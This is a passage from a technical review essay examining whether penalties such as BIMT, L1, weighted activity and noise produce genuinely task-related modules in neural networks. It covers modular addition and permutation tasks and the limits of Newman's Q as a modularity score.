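where g₁ is zero for all the training data. They point out that noise in the hidden neurons makes the cancellation inexact, so g₁ becomes a source of error. To test this, they trained networks without noise, some with L2 and some with a penalty derived from the noise formula, and then added multiplicative noise during testing. Given enough training data, the networks with the noise-derived penalty made smaller errors, and their advantage appeared together with the fourth eigengap.

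The argument doesn't fully explain why networks split. Additive noise also disturbs the cancelling paths, but the wiring stays mixed because the split network's outputs pick up just as much noise. Noise can favor the split only if mixing makes the noise stronger, for example because mixed neurons have to be more active.

Influences that cancel contribute nothing to the prediction, but the connections carrying them still add to an L1 penalty on weights, and in BIMT longer connections add more. Training should therefore favor networks without those connections. In the two-input example, deleting them is not enough, because they also carry the wanted signals, which the network has to reroute.

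In the linear copying task, the network with the smallest L1 penalty is split into separate channels. Let a be the total size of the weights entering output i, and b the total size of the weights leaving input i. The signal must reach output i with strength 1, and its strength cannot exceed a × b, so a + b is at least 2. The total for n channels is therefore at least 2n. A network reaches that minimum only if each input feeds one hidden neuron of its own and each output receives a connection only from that neuron. The result still holds when the penalty is weighted by connection length, if these connections can run straight, since no connection is shorter than y*.

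For nonlinear networks, the argument is only a heuristic. Two channels may share a hidden neuron, and separating them may require two copies of it, each with its own penalized weights. Even when the split network has the lowest penalty, gradient descent may not reach it.

The evidence on L1 is mixed. Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden neurons on this copying task and describe the result under L1 as sparse but not modular. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as modular. The network with the lowest L1 penalty would use four hidden neurons and leave 28 idle, whereas Qian and colleagues look for a layer in which every neuron belongs to one of four groups. Idle neurons can also distort the eigenvalues, because the rescaling gives their tiny leftover weights as much influence as the weights of working neurons. In the three-layer network, L1 again gave sparse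 wiring, but the eigenvalues were too unstable for a reliable count of clusters.

### Charging for weights and activity together

The penalty that Qian and colleagues derived from noise allowed them to train without any. They call it weighted activity. For multiplicative noise, it is

L_WA = Σ w² h²

where the sum runs over all connections in all layers, w is the weight and h is the activity of the neuron that the connection leaves. The formula ignores how noise in one layer spreads through later ones, so for deep networks it is an approximation. It nevertheless produced four clusters in the three-layer network, and so did the version for Poisson noise.

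A penalty on activity alone also separated the four functions, but it silenced some neurons permanently. Under the penalty on weighted activity, by contrast, a neuron with weak outgoing connections adds almost nothing to the penalty when active, so it can still be recruited later in training. Dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, also led to modular wiring when each neuron had a 5 per cent chance of being switched off. This fits the noise account, because switching off a more active neuron causes a larger disturbance.

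The nonlinearity also affects the result. In their main experiments, Qian and colleagues used the leaky ReLU, which passes positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. Replacing it with the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent weakened the clusters under the same penalty. Both functions flatten for large sums, and the hyperbolic tangent is almost linear for small ones.

Separation also reduces accuracy. Qian and colleagues increased the strength of multiplicative noise in a small network and measured the error with the noise turned off, averaging over five runs. The error and the fourth eigengap rose together. The main experiments used a noise strength of 0.1, which roughly balances the two effects. The four clean clusters therefore depend on a well-chosen noise strength as well as the right kind of noise, much as BIMT's graphs depend on λ.

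In return, the network gains accuracy, mainly outside its training data. Qian and colleagues trained networks on a bell-shaped function of x₁ and x₂, using only points where the two inputs had the same sign, and tested them where the signs differed. A network built with a separate module for each input was about as accurate on the new points as on the old ones, while a fully connected network was much worse. In two or three of 20 runs, however, the modular network learned a different function that matched the training points but was wrong elsewhere. Because the researchers built in the modules, the experiment shows how much a split helps a network that already has one, but does not test whether a penalty would have produced the split.

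### The parts of BIMT, added one at a time

Liu and colleagues compared five training methods on the product formula: no penalty, plain L1, L1 with distance weighting, L1 with neuron swaps, and L1 with both, which is BIMT. The plain L1 network was sparse, but they judged it neither modular nor as sparse as it could be. Adding distance weighting or swaps alone gave a reasonably interpretable graph. BIMT gave the graph that was easiest to read, "at least visually".

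Unlike the distance penalty, swaps leave the connections intact, and plain L1 ignores positions, so L1 with swaps should produce essentially the plain L1 network in a tidier layout. If that network became readable once rearranged, some of its structure was present without the distance penalty.

Distance weighting can change which connections survive. Liu and colleagues set the smallest weights and biases of each trained network to zero and recorded how the test loss rose as they removed more. BIMT and L1 with distance weighting gave the best trade-offs between sparsity and loss, ahead of plain L1. On this formula, the distance penalty seems to have made the network simpler, while the swaps mainly made that simplicity visible. But part of the improvement could come from the overall strength of the penalty, because removing the distance term by setting A to zero also lowers the penalty on every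 sideways connection. A fair comparison would therefore also adjust λ.

On one formula, BIMT had a higher test loss than the unpenalized network and a lower one than plain L1. On two of the other three formulas, plain L1 had a lower loss than BIMT, so the comparison does not establish a general ranking.

### When splitting is the cheapest code

Dorrell and colleagues give an exact condition under which a modular code, in which each hidden neuron depends on at most one variable, has the lowest penalty. Their theorem covers linear autoencoders that have more hidden neurons than variables, keep hidden activity nonnegative, and reconstruct every data point perfectly. The penalty is the average squared activity of the hidden neurons plus λ times the sum of squared weights.

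Shift each variable sⱼ so that its mean is zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best code is then modular if and only if

(min w·s)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes at least two variables. Each minimum is the lowest value in the data, the angle brackets stand for an average over the data, and the middle sum runs over all ordered pairs of different variables. If the inequality fails for even one mixture, the best code contains mixed neurons. The constant λ does not appear, because a split code already has the smallest possible weight penalty for a given encoding strength, so the decision rests on activity.

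The minima matter because a neuron whose activity cannot be negative needs a bias large enough to offset its lowest input. Suppose that two variables take only the values −1 and 1 and that all four combinations are equally common. With one neuron for each variable, both biases are 1, and the total average squared activity is 4. Rotating the code by 45 degrees, as in the copying example, raises both biases to 1.41 and the total to 6, because both variables can be at their lowest at once. Now suppose that the data points are (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The two variables never reach their minima together, so the rotated code's biases fall to 0.71 and its total is 2, compared with 3 for the split code.

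Statistical independence is a stronger requirement than this condition. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Independent variables always satisfy the condition because they can reach their extremes together, but dependent variables can satisfy it too. In the example with four corners, suppose that 90 per cent of the data lie at the two corners where the variables are equal. Their correlation is then 0.8, but the best code is still split because all four combinations still occur. Dorrell and colleagues show that the best code is modular whenever every pair of variables reaches all its extreme combinations. A lack of correlation is not enough, since the variables in the second example are uncorrelated and the best code mixes them.

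Dorrell and colleagues found in experiments with linear autoencoders that removing a single data point was enough to turn a modular code into a mixed one. Across many generated datasets, the condition predicted which codes would be modular, while a measure of statistical dependence did not. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. When they allowed some error, very rare points no longer affected the best code.

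The theorem does not cover nonlinear networks, but the paper's experiments showed the same pattern in them. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. With ReLU neurons and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden layer separated the two answers when they varied independently, but it did not without those constraints. Removing extreme combinations of the answers from the data increasingly mixed them in the hidden layer, whereas removing combinations along the diagonal did not.

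This theory fills the gap in the cancellation argument. When activity cannot fall below zero, mixing can force neurons to be more active, which increases both activity-dependent noise and the weighted-activity penalty. Qian and colleagues' network uses a leaky ReLU, which allows negative activity but only at a tenth of the usual size, so the explanation probably applies to their network but is not proven for it. Their inputs also covered every combination of values between −2 and 2, which is the most favorable case for a split code.

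BIMT's formula experiments share that advantage, because Liu and colleagues sampled each input independently between −1 and 1. The theorem does not apply to BIMT itself, because BIMT penalizes weights rather than activity and its SiLU neurons can have slightly negative outputs. Training BIMT on the same formulas with some extreme combinations of inputs removed would test whether its modules depend on the range of the data as well as on the formula.

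## Modular addition and permutations: a split that appears only in the right coordinates

In each of BIMT's two algorithmic tasks, a network learns a table that lists one answer for each pair of inputs. In modular addition, the inputs are two numbers a and b from 0 to 58, and the answer c is the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. In the permutation task, the inputs are two of the 24 ways of rearranging four objects, and the answer is the rearrangement that results from carrying out one after the other.

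The network receives these inputs as tokens, arbitrary labels that carry no information about size or order. Each token has an embedding, a list of 32 numbers that training adjusts. The embeddings of a and b pass side by side through two hidden layers, and the network's answer is the c with the highest score. Liu and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the pairs and tested on the rest. They set λ a hundred times as large as for the formulas. In the journal version, they report 100 per cent accuracy on both tasks, with or without BIMT.

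The derivative tests for formulas cannot show whether these tasks split, because the inputs are tokens, which have no neighboring values to compare. Each task also has only two inputs, and the answer always depends on both, so any split can appear only after the inputs are rewritten in other coordinates.

### Addition modulo 60 splits, and addition modulo 59 does not

No two of the numbers 3, 4 and 5 share a factor greater than 1, and their product is 60. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders of a number modulo 3, 4 and 5 therefore determine the number modulo 60. For example, 37 has the remainders 1, 1 and 2, and 45 has the remainders 0, 1 and 0. Adding the remainders separately for each modulus gives 1, 2 and 2, which are the remainders of 22, and 37 + 45 is 22 modulo 60. A network that received the remainders as inputs could solve the task in three unconnected pieces, so in these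 coordinates the task has disjoint outputs.

Addition modulo 59 has no such pieces. A self-contained smaller addition would require sorting the 59 numbers into classes so that the classes of a and b determine the class of their sum. The classes would have to be the same size, and because 59 is prime, the only possibilities are one class of 59 numbers or 59 classes of one number each.

However, functions on the 59 numbers do decompose. Every such function is a constant plus a sum of waves of the form cos(2πkx/59 + phase), where the frequency k runs from 1 to 29. (The frequencies from 30 to 58 repeat the same waves.) Addition acts on each wave separately, because adding b to x shifts the phase of wave k by 2πkb/59 and leaves its frequency unchanged. We can picture each number a at the angle 2πka/59 on a circle, so that adding b means turning the circle. A network that computes the total angle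 can give each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other. It can also add up the scores from several frequencies.

Every nonzero frequency k modulo 59 determines the whole answer, because kx takes a different value modulo 59 for each x. These frequencies therefore differ from subtasks such as the remainders modulo 3, 4 and 5, which each determine only part of the answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that any choice of nonzero frequencies is enough for an odd prime modulus. With suitable weights, a ReLU network gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. Modulo 60, some frequencies determine only part of the answer. For example, frequency 20 gives only the remainder modulo 3, since cos(2π × 20x/60) is the same as cos(2πx/3).

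### Why one frequency is expensive

A single frequency identifies the right answer by a narrow margin. The closest wrong answer is one step away on the circle, so its score is lower by 1 − cos(2π/59), or about 0.0057. This margin is the same for every frequency, because changing k only reorders the numbers around the circle.

Several frequencies work much better together, because two numbers that are close on one circle can be far apart on another. With frequencies 1, 4 and 15, an answer that is wrong by 1 loses 0.0057 on the first circle, 0.0894 on the second and 1.0266 on the third, for a total of 1.12, and every other wrong answer loses more.

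The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the right answer is 100 times as likely as the highest-scoring wrong answer when their scores differ by 4.6. The table shows the factor by which each wave would have to be multiplied to reach that difference.

| Frequencies | Smallest gap | Strength needed for each wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0057 | about 810 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.32 | about 15 |
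| 1, 4 and 15 | 1.12 | about 4 |

The weights shrink less than the wave's strength does, because a score grows with the product of the weights in successive layers. BIMT's network has four layers of weights, counting the embedding, so cutting a wave's strength by a factor of 198 lets the weights shrink by a factor of only about 3.8. Each frequency also needs its own set of weights. Ignoring biases and imperfect waves, I roughly estimate that three frequencies need about 80 per cent of the total weight that one needs, and two need about 73 per cent. A penalty on weights therefore favors a few frequencies over one, but does not single out three.

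*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proves more generally that, when frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, the paper's bound implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving a smallest gap above 0.4. Networks with a single frequency are possible, but the paper's searches rarely produced them.

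Networks also use several frequencies because of how their neurons compute the scores. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyzed two-layer networks in which each neuron has one frequency, k. For modulus 59, a neuron contributes the desired wave and two unwanted ones, all multiplied by cos²(πk(a − b)/59). This factor is below 0.1 for about a fifth of all pairs, so other frequencies are needed to cover the pairs on which k is weak. In another network trained modulo 59, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that a neuron's largest secondary frequency was almost always twice its main one, and that this secondary frequency compensated for the weakness.

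### A network can ignore a split that exists

By the same arithmetic, the exact split of addition modulo 60 separates the answers less well than a mixture of remainders does, which is one reason a network might not use it. Frequencies 20, 15 and 12, which give the remainders modulo 3, 4 and 5, have a smallest gap of 0.69. Frequencies 1, 4 and 15, the first two of which mix information from different remainders, have a smallest gap of 1.09.

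Ordinary networks don't seem to use this split. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on prime and composite moduli and concluded that the type of modulus made little difference to what the networks learned, although a frequency that divides the modulus sometimes had fewer neurons. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 15, which splits into arithmetic modulo 3 and modulo 5. Each neuron learned one frequency, and the neurons spread evenly over all the nonzero frequencies. Of the 14 nonzero frequencies, 8 depend on the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5 together, so more than half of the neurons mixed the two parts of the task.

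None of these networks had a connection cost, and adding one might change the results. Training networks with BIMT on addition modulo 60 and modulo 59 would be a good test, because the two tasks are almost the same size but only addition modulo 60 splits into independent parts. The published BIMT experiments include only modulo 59.

### Three branches and the voting claim

BIMT's network for addition modulo 59 looks like a tree with three roots, which Liu and colleagues label A, B and C. The 59 embeddings form a circle in the two dimensions that feed branch A and another in the two that feed branch B, as we would expect if each branch used one frequency. They form a bow tie in the three dimensions that feed branch C. Plotting a wave against another with twice its frequency traces a figure of eight, so branch C may combine two such frequencies, but Liu and colleagues do not list them.

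They then knocked out one branch at a time. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 15.25 per cent without A, 29.33 per cent without B and 33.67 per cent without C. Guessing would give 1.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the modules cooperate in a way "similar to majority voting for error correction".

The figures rule out a literal majority vote. If each branch voted for one answer and the majority won, at least two branches would have to vote correctly on every pair of inputs for the network to always be right. Knocking out the third branch would leave those two correct votes, so the network would still answer each pair correctly under at least one of the three knockouts. The three knockout accuracies would therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, even if every tie counted as an error, but they add up to 78.25 per cent.

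Clean waves would not explain the drops either, because removing any one of the frequencies 1, 4 and 15 would leave a smallest gap between 0.10 and 0.23, which is narrow but still puts the right answer first for every pair. The branches of BIMT's network must therefore contribute errors large enough to outweigh such gaps, and these errors must offset one another when all three branches are present. The formula from He and colleagues suggests where some of these errors might come from. In their wide networks for modular addition, many neurons share a frequency and their unwanted waves cancel. They also call this majority voting, but the mechanism is the addition of scores. A very sparse network has fewer neurons in each branch to cancel the unwanted waves.

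The knockouts show that the network needs all three branches, but not that each has a distinct job. Part of the damage may come from the knockout itself, because later neurons receive inputs unlike any they received in training. Comparing the drops with those from random removals would help to judge how unusual they are. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) makes such a comparison for networks trained modulo 31. It measures accuracy after removing the strongest frequencies and after removing the same number at random, with 20 random draws per network. Liu and colleagues do not report a comparable control for their branches.

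### What splits in the permutation task

The task of combining two permutations of four objects, a and b, splits only partly. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and the parities of a and b determine the parity of the answer. A larger part of the task is also self-contained. Four objects can form two pairs in three ways, and every permutation rearranges these three pairings. The rearrangements made by a and b determine the one made by the answer.

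But each rearrangement of the pairings belongs to four permutations. To pick the right one, the network has to use information about how one of the inputs rearranges the pairings. The remaining part of the task therefore depends on the self-contained part, whereas the three remainders in addition modulo 60 do not depend on one another.

For permutations, the counterpart of a frequency is an irreducible representation. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into the same pattern of smaller blocks. The 24 permutations have five irreducible representations.

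| Representation | Dimension | Matrix entries | What the matrix reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | Whether the permutation is even or odd |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 4 | How it rearranges the three pairings |
| Standard | 3 | 9 | The whole permutation |
| Standard times sign | 3 | 9 | The whole permutation |

There are 24 entries in total, and every function on the 24 permutations is a weighted sum of them, just as every function on the 59 numbers is a sum of waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes how a network can use a representation to combine permutations. The network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The candidate's score is the trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). For the right answer, the final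 matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

A single representation separates the right answer from the wrong ones much better here than a single frequency does modulo 59. In the standard representation, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1, so the gap is 2. Adding the sign raises the gap to 3 and requires only one more matrix entry. A penalty on weights is therefore less likely to favor a second large representation, but it may still favor adding the sign.

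### Nine active neurons and a 3 × 3 matrix

After BIMT training, only 9 of the 32 embedding neurons were active. In the main text, Liu and colleagues describe this number as "exactly agreeing with the representation theory argument" of Chughtai and colleagues, because the group has a representation by 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries. The appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper contradicts this interpretation.

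One of the nine neurons encodes the sign, with opposite values for even and odd permutations. Entries from different irreducible representations are orthogonal, so no weighted sum of the nine entries of the standard representation can produce the sign. The other eight neurons are too few to hold nine independent entries, so the match between nine neurons and nine entries is a coincidence.

The network that Chughtai and colleagues trained on the 120 permutations of five objects shows what a real match would look like. It used the sign representation, which has one entry, and the standard representation, which has four dimensions and therefore 16 entries. Its embeddings had rank 17, the sum of the two. For four objects, the same combination would need ten active neurons (9 + 1).

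Liu and colleagues also searched for the linear transformation of the standard representation that best matched the learned embeddings. The best fit left 0.56 of the embeddings' squared norm unexplained, and all 100 starting points for the search gave the same value. If all nine neurons had the same norm, the sign neuron would account for only 0.11 of the squared norm, so most of the mismatch would come from the other eight.

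Liu and colleagues infer that the embedding involves some nonlinearity, but the result does not require it. The entries of all five representations together can reproduce any function on the group, so the unexplained part may belong to representations that the fit left out. Their conjecture that the network combines several sparse representations is close to this explanation.

After rescaling, the values of the eight remaining neurons are close to 1, −1 or 0, and Liu and colleagues relate the nonzero values to subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining any two gives another member, and combining every member with one fixed permutation gives a coset. For example, the six permutations that move the first object to third place form a coset. McCracken and colleagues point out that earlier work found circuits based on cosets in networks trained on permutations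 without BIMT, so such neurons can form without its distance penalty.

The penalty probably helped to make the embedding sparse. Liu and colleagues calculate an embedding's effective number of entries from the entropy of the entries' absolute values. This number would be 216 if all nine neurons had equally large values for all 24 permutations. It was about 80 for the learned embedding, compared with 108, 120 and 153 for three ways of writing the standard representation. An L1 penalty favors a sparse mixture even if the mixture resembles no single representation. Since Liu and colleagues report no knockouts for this network, the evidence for its modules comes from the wiring and the pattern of its embeddings.

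### What comes from the group, the penalty and chance

Liu and colleagues tested the addition network's stability by adding random noise to its initial weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left the modules mostly in place but considerably changed the connections from the second hidden layer to the output. They suggest that training has many branching points where a tiny difference can lead to another solution. BIMT's swaps may add more of these points, because each swap is an all-or-nothing choice between positions that may be about equally good.

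Different random seeds changed the modules more. The networks still looked like trees, and many had repeated groups of three neurons in the first hidden layer feeding one neuron in the second. The number of modules varied but was usually odd, which Liu and colleagues count as support for voting. An odd number prevents ties when each voter chooses one answer, but ties are rarely a problem when a network adds up continuous scores. It would take many seeds to show that the odd numbers are not due to chance.

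Multiplying all the numbers by the same nonzero k rearranges them without changing the rules of addition modulo 59, and this can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. The full addition table therefore doesn't favor any nonzero frequency over another, so the choice must come from the initial weights, the sample of training pairs or, in BIMT, the layout. He and colleagues show how the initial weights can determine the frequency in ordinary networks. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts out strongest and with its phases best aligned grows fastest and suppresses the rest.

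The representations of the permutation group are not interchangeable in this way. In ordinary networks trained on the same 24 permutations, He and colleagues found that neurons learned higher-dimensional representations more often, because random initial weights contain more of them. Chance still matters, since Chughtai and colleagues found that the learned representations varied with the random seed.

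It is harder to say how much the connection penalty contributes to the small number of branches. A two-layer network for addition modulo 23, studied by He and colleagues, had 512 neurons and used all 11 frequencies. But McCracken and colleagues, using only an L2 penalty, found that the number of frequencies fell sharply when they added a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings. BIMT's network has both features, so it might have used only a few frequencies even without the connection penalty.

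The penalty's effect on the layout is clearer. Earlier studies had to process the embeddings after training to make the circles visible. In BIMT's network, the circles line up with individual neurons, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the L1 penalty on the embeddings. The distance term and the swaps then make the branches visible, as they did with the formulas' modules.

For modular addition, the group supplies 29 equivalent frequencies, chance largely determines which of them the network uses, and the penalty makes the result sparse and easy to see. The number of branches, three, comes from the trained network, not from the group. Addition modulo 59 has no subtasks, so a researcher who did not know the task and took the branches for subtasks would be wrong. For permutations, the sign neuron does correspond to a self-contained part of the task, but one can infer little from the number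 of active neurons about which representations the network uses.

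## What a modularity score measures, and the comparisons it needs

Newman's Q measures how well a graph divides into groups. When researchers apply it to a neural network, each neuron is a node and the absolute value of each weight is usually the strength of a link. For a given division into groups,

Q = Σₛ [ Lₛ/L − (Dₛ/2L)² ]

Here L is the total strength of all links, and Lₛ is the strength of the links inside group s. Dₛ is the total strength of the link ends in group s, so a link inside the group counts twice.

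The fraction Lₛ/L is the share of the total strength that stays inside the group. The squared fraction is the share that would stay inside if someone paired the link ends at random but kept each neuron's total strength the same. If one group contains the whole network, Q is 1 − 1 = 0. Two equal halves with no link between them contribute 1/2 − 1/4 each, so Q is 0.5. Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/r for r groups, so only a network with many groups can come close to 1.

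The formula scores one division of a network, so software scores the network by searching for the division with the highest Q. Neither the formula nor the search uses the network's inputs, outputs or activity, so Q, like the eigengap that Qian and colleagues used, measures only structural modularity.

### A ring whose modules have no jobs

Suppose that 100 nodes form a ring, and each has a link of strength 1 to its two neighbors. The ring has 100 links. Cutting it into 10 arcs of 10 nodes breaks 10 links and leaves 90 inside the arcs. Each arc has a tenth of the link ends, so the squared fractions add up to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The score is

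Q = 1 − 10/100 − 1/10 = 0.8

This is a high score, but no arc has a function of its own. The boundaries are also arbitrary, because shifting all ten cuts by one node gives different arcs with the same Q.

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) shows that the best modularity score, Q, for a ring of S nodes is about 1 − 2/√S. This gives 0.8 for 100 nodes and 0.98 for 10,000. Adding longer links lowers the score. If each node in the 100-node ring were also linked to its second through fifth neighbors on both sides, the best Q would be about 0.65. Removing those links would raise Q to 0.8 without any task, and a connection cost also pushes a network toward shorter links and a higher Q.

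### Sparse random graphs also score well

Guimerà and colleagues also studied graphs in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. With 200 nodes and a 2 per cent chance of a link between each pair, each node has about four links. The best division has about seven groups and a Q of about 0.5. In a typical division into seven equal groups, each group would contain about 8 links, but in the best division each contains about 36. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some happen to put many links inside the groups. The squared term in Q does not correct for this, because it gives the share of links expected inside groups that were chosen before looking at the links.

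The effect is larger in sparser graphs. According to an approximate formula by Guimerà and colleagues, a 200-node random graph scores about 0.2 with an average of 20 links per node and about 0.5 with an average of 4. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* gives a different formula, in which the score is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the average number of links per node. Both formulas imply that removing links at random raises Q.

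A penalty that favors few, short connections can therefore raise Q whatever the task. A high Q alone cannot show whether BIMT's modules are more than a side effect of its penalty.

### BIMT's scores on eight tasks

Liu and colleagues report Q for all eight tasks in the journal version, as means and standard deviations over five random seeds. Two of the tasks are new here. In the two-moons task, a network classifies points from two interlocking crescents. In in-context regression, a small transformer sees one example of a straight line through the origin and predicts another point on it. The last column, calculated from the means, shows how much of the increase from no penalty to BIMT already appears with plain L1.

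| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Part of the increase that L1 gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence formula | 0.207 ± 0.025 | 0.512 ± 0.042 | 0.581 ± 0.042 | 82% |
| Feature-sharing formula | 0.151 ± 0.015 | 0.456 ± 0.035 | 0.543 ± 0.063 | 78% |
| Composition formula | 0.145 ± 0.023 | 0.328 ± 0.027 | 0.392 ± 0.021 | 74% |
| Two moons | 0.291 ± 0.032 | 0.289 ± 0.016 | 0.338 ± 0.039 | None |
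| Modular addition | 0.194 ± 0.028 | 0.435 ± 0.028 | 0.535 ± 0.027 | 71% |
| Permutations | 0.129 ± 0.012 | 0.371 ± 0.031 | 0.634 ± 0.043 | 48% |
| In-context regression | 0.085 ± 0.014 | 0.083 ± 0.010 | 0.161 ± 0.013 | None |
| MNIST | 0.073 ± 0.005 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.238 ± 0.021 | 16% |

BIMT has the highest mean on every task. But on the three formulas, plain L1 gives at least 74 per cent of the increase, even though it ignores positions. The table does not show whether L1 helps the network find the split in the task or only makes the network sparse, which raises Q even in random graphs.

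The rest of the increase probably comes from the distance weighting, because swapping neurons does not change the graph. But BIMT's networks may also be sparser than the L1 networks, since the main text doesn't give the strength of the L1 penalty. Sparsity also complicates a later comparison. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an automatic circuit search ran faster on BIMT networks than on networks trained with L1 alone, and attributes the speed to the BIMT networks' greater sparsity.

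The scores do not match how well the tasks split into subtasks. Permutations, which split only partly, have the highest Q. Modular addition modulo 59 has no subtasks, yet its score of 0.535 is almost the same as that of the feature-sharing formula, which is a set of exact sums. The networks differ in size and shape, so the scores do not rank the tasks fairly. But the modular addition result shows that a Q above 0.5 does not prove that a task has subtasks.

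The groups used to compute Q also don't have to match the modules in the diagrams. BIMT's published diagram for the independence formula shows two separate parts. Two groups can score at most 0.5, but the average Q for this formula is 0.581, so in at least some runs the best division had three or more groups. The extra groups might reflect a real split, since one of the outputs is a sum of two functions. They might also be pieces of a single module, like the arcs of the ring.

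In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied the Louvain algorithm, a standard search for the division with the highest Q, to networks trained with a BIMT-style penalty. The algorithm often split modules that ran through several layers into smaller groups. They attribute this to the many connections that leave each input and to neurons connecting only to adjacent layers. To correct it, they left out the inputs at first and then merged groups, using a score that also accounted for which neurons were active together.

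### What the reviewers asked

Liu and colleagues added the table of Q at a reviewer's request. In *Entropy*'s published peer-review record, Reviewer 1 wrote that "it is questionable whether some of the resulting network structures have modules", asked how many modules the networks had and how modular they were, and suggested Newman's method. The table gives Q but not the number of modules, and the reviewer recommended publication after it was added. None of the three reviewers asked what Q would be for a network whose wiring was unrelated to the task.

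The same reviewer also questioned whether BIMT was useful if it reduced performance. Liu and colleagues replied that BIMT encourages both sparsity and modularity, so it was unclear which caused the drop in performance. With this reply, they added to the paper their call for a rigorous definition of task modularity and a call to disentangle sparsity from modularity. Their reply was about accuracy, but the same problem affects Q.

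### One task under a stronger and stronger penalty

One can see what a penalty does to Q by keeping the task fixed and changing only the penalty. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* does this with one task, classifying spoken digits from the Spiking Heidelberg Digits dataset. The network receives the recordings as brief pulses on 700 input channels. Most of the analysis uses recurrent networks with 128 hidden neurons, which also communicate by pulses. In the spatial networks, the delay between two neurons equals the distance between them, and training moves the neurons to find useful delays.

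The study compares plain L1 in networks with freely chosen delays, plain L1 in spatial networks, and distance-scaled L1 in spatial networks. Dividing each distance by the average kept the overall strength of the scaled penalty comparable to that of plain L1. All three conditions used the same task, so the task cannot explain why Q kept rising with the strength of the distance penalty but peaked earlier under plain L1. A stronger penalty might still have exposed more of the task's structure, but accuracy fell as the penalty grew, and the precise roles of the clusters are unclear, according to the study.

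The study also measured the clustering coefficient, which is how often two neurons that connect to the same neuron also connect to each other. Plain L1 raised it further above its value for shuffled weights than the distance penalty did. Whether one penalty produces more structure than another therefore depends on the measure.

The study also trained networks without any penalty and then deleted between 5 and 30 per cent of their connections, starting with the longest. Q rose clearly in the spatial networks, while in networks with freely chosen delays it rose about as much as in a random matrix. The networks learned nothing new about the task during this step, so removing long connections can by itself raise Q.

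### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The table shows the results to expect from six comparisons if the penalty alone produces BIMT's modules, and the results to expect if the modules reflect the task.

| Comparison | If the penalty alone produces the modules | If the modules reflect the task |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights, keeping sparsity and connection lengths | The trained network scores about the same as its shuffled copies | The trained network scores higher |
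| Train on random labels | Q stays high | Q falls to about the level of the shuffled copies |
| Mix the inputs with a random rotation | Q hardly changes | Inputs no longer separate, and Q falls |
| Couple the parts of the target gradually | Q hardly changes | Connections between the parts appear and grow |
| Repeat with other seeds | Groups have similar sizes but different members | The same inputs and outputs belong together each time |
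| Switch off one module | The damage spreads across subtasks | Only one subtask suffers |

The main text of the BIMT paper reports no tests of Q that use shuffled weights, random labels, rotated inputs or gradual coupling. Others may since have tried some of these tests on networks with a length penalty. The closest evidence on shuffled weights and random labels comes from ordinary networks.

### What shuffled weights and random labels showed in ordinary networks

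Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons of fully connected networks into 12 groups and measured the groups' separation with the n-cut instead of Q. For each group, they divided the strength of the links leaving it by the sum of its neurons' total link strengths, and added the 12 fractions. A lower n-cut means better separation. They then shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured the n-cut again. The table gives average results for networks after pruning removed 90 per cent of their weights.

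| Task and training | Trained network | Shuffled copies | Runs better than all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no regularizer | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Polynomials, L1 | 6.67 | 8.47 | 5 of 5 |
| Memorized random images and labels | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

The L1 results on MNIST show why a raw score can be misleading. Before pruning, networks trained with L1 had an n-cut of 9.06, compared with 10.02 without it, so they looked more modular. But their shuffled copies averaged 6.50, which means the trained arrangement was less modular than a random one. L1 had changed the weights in a way that made almost any arrangement easier to divide.

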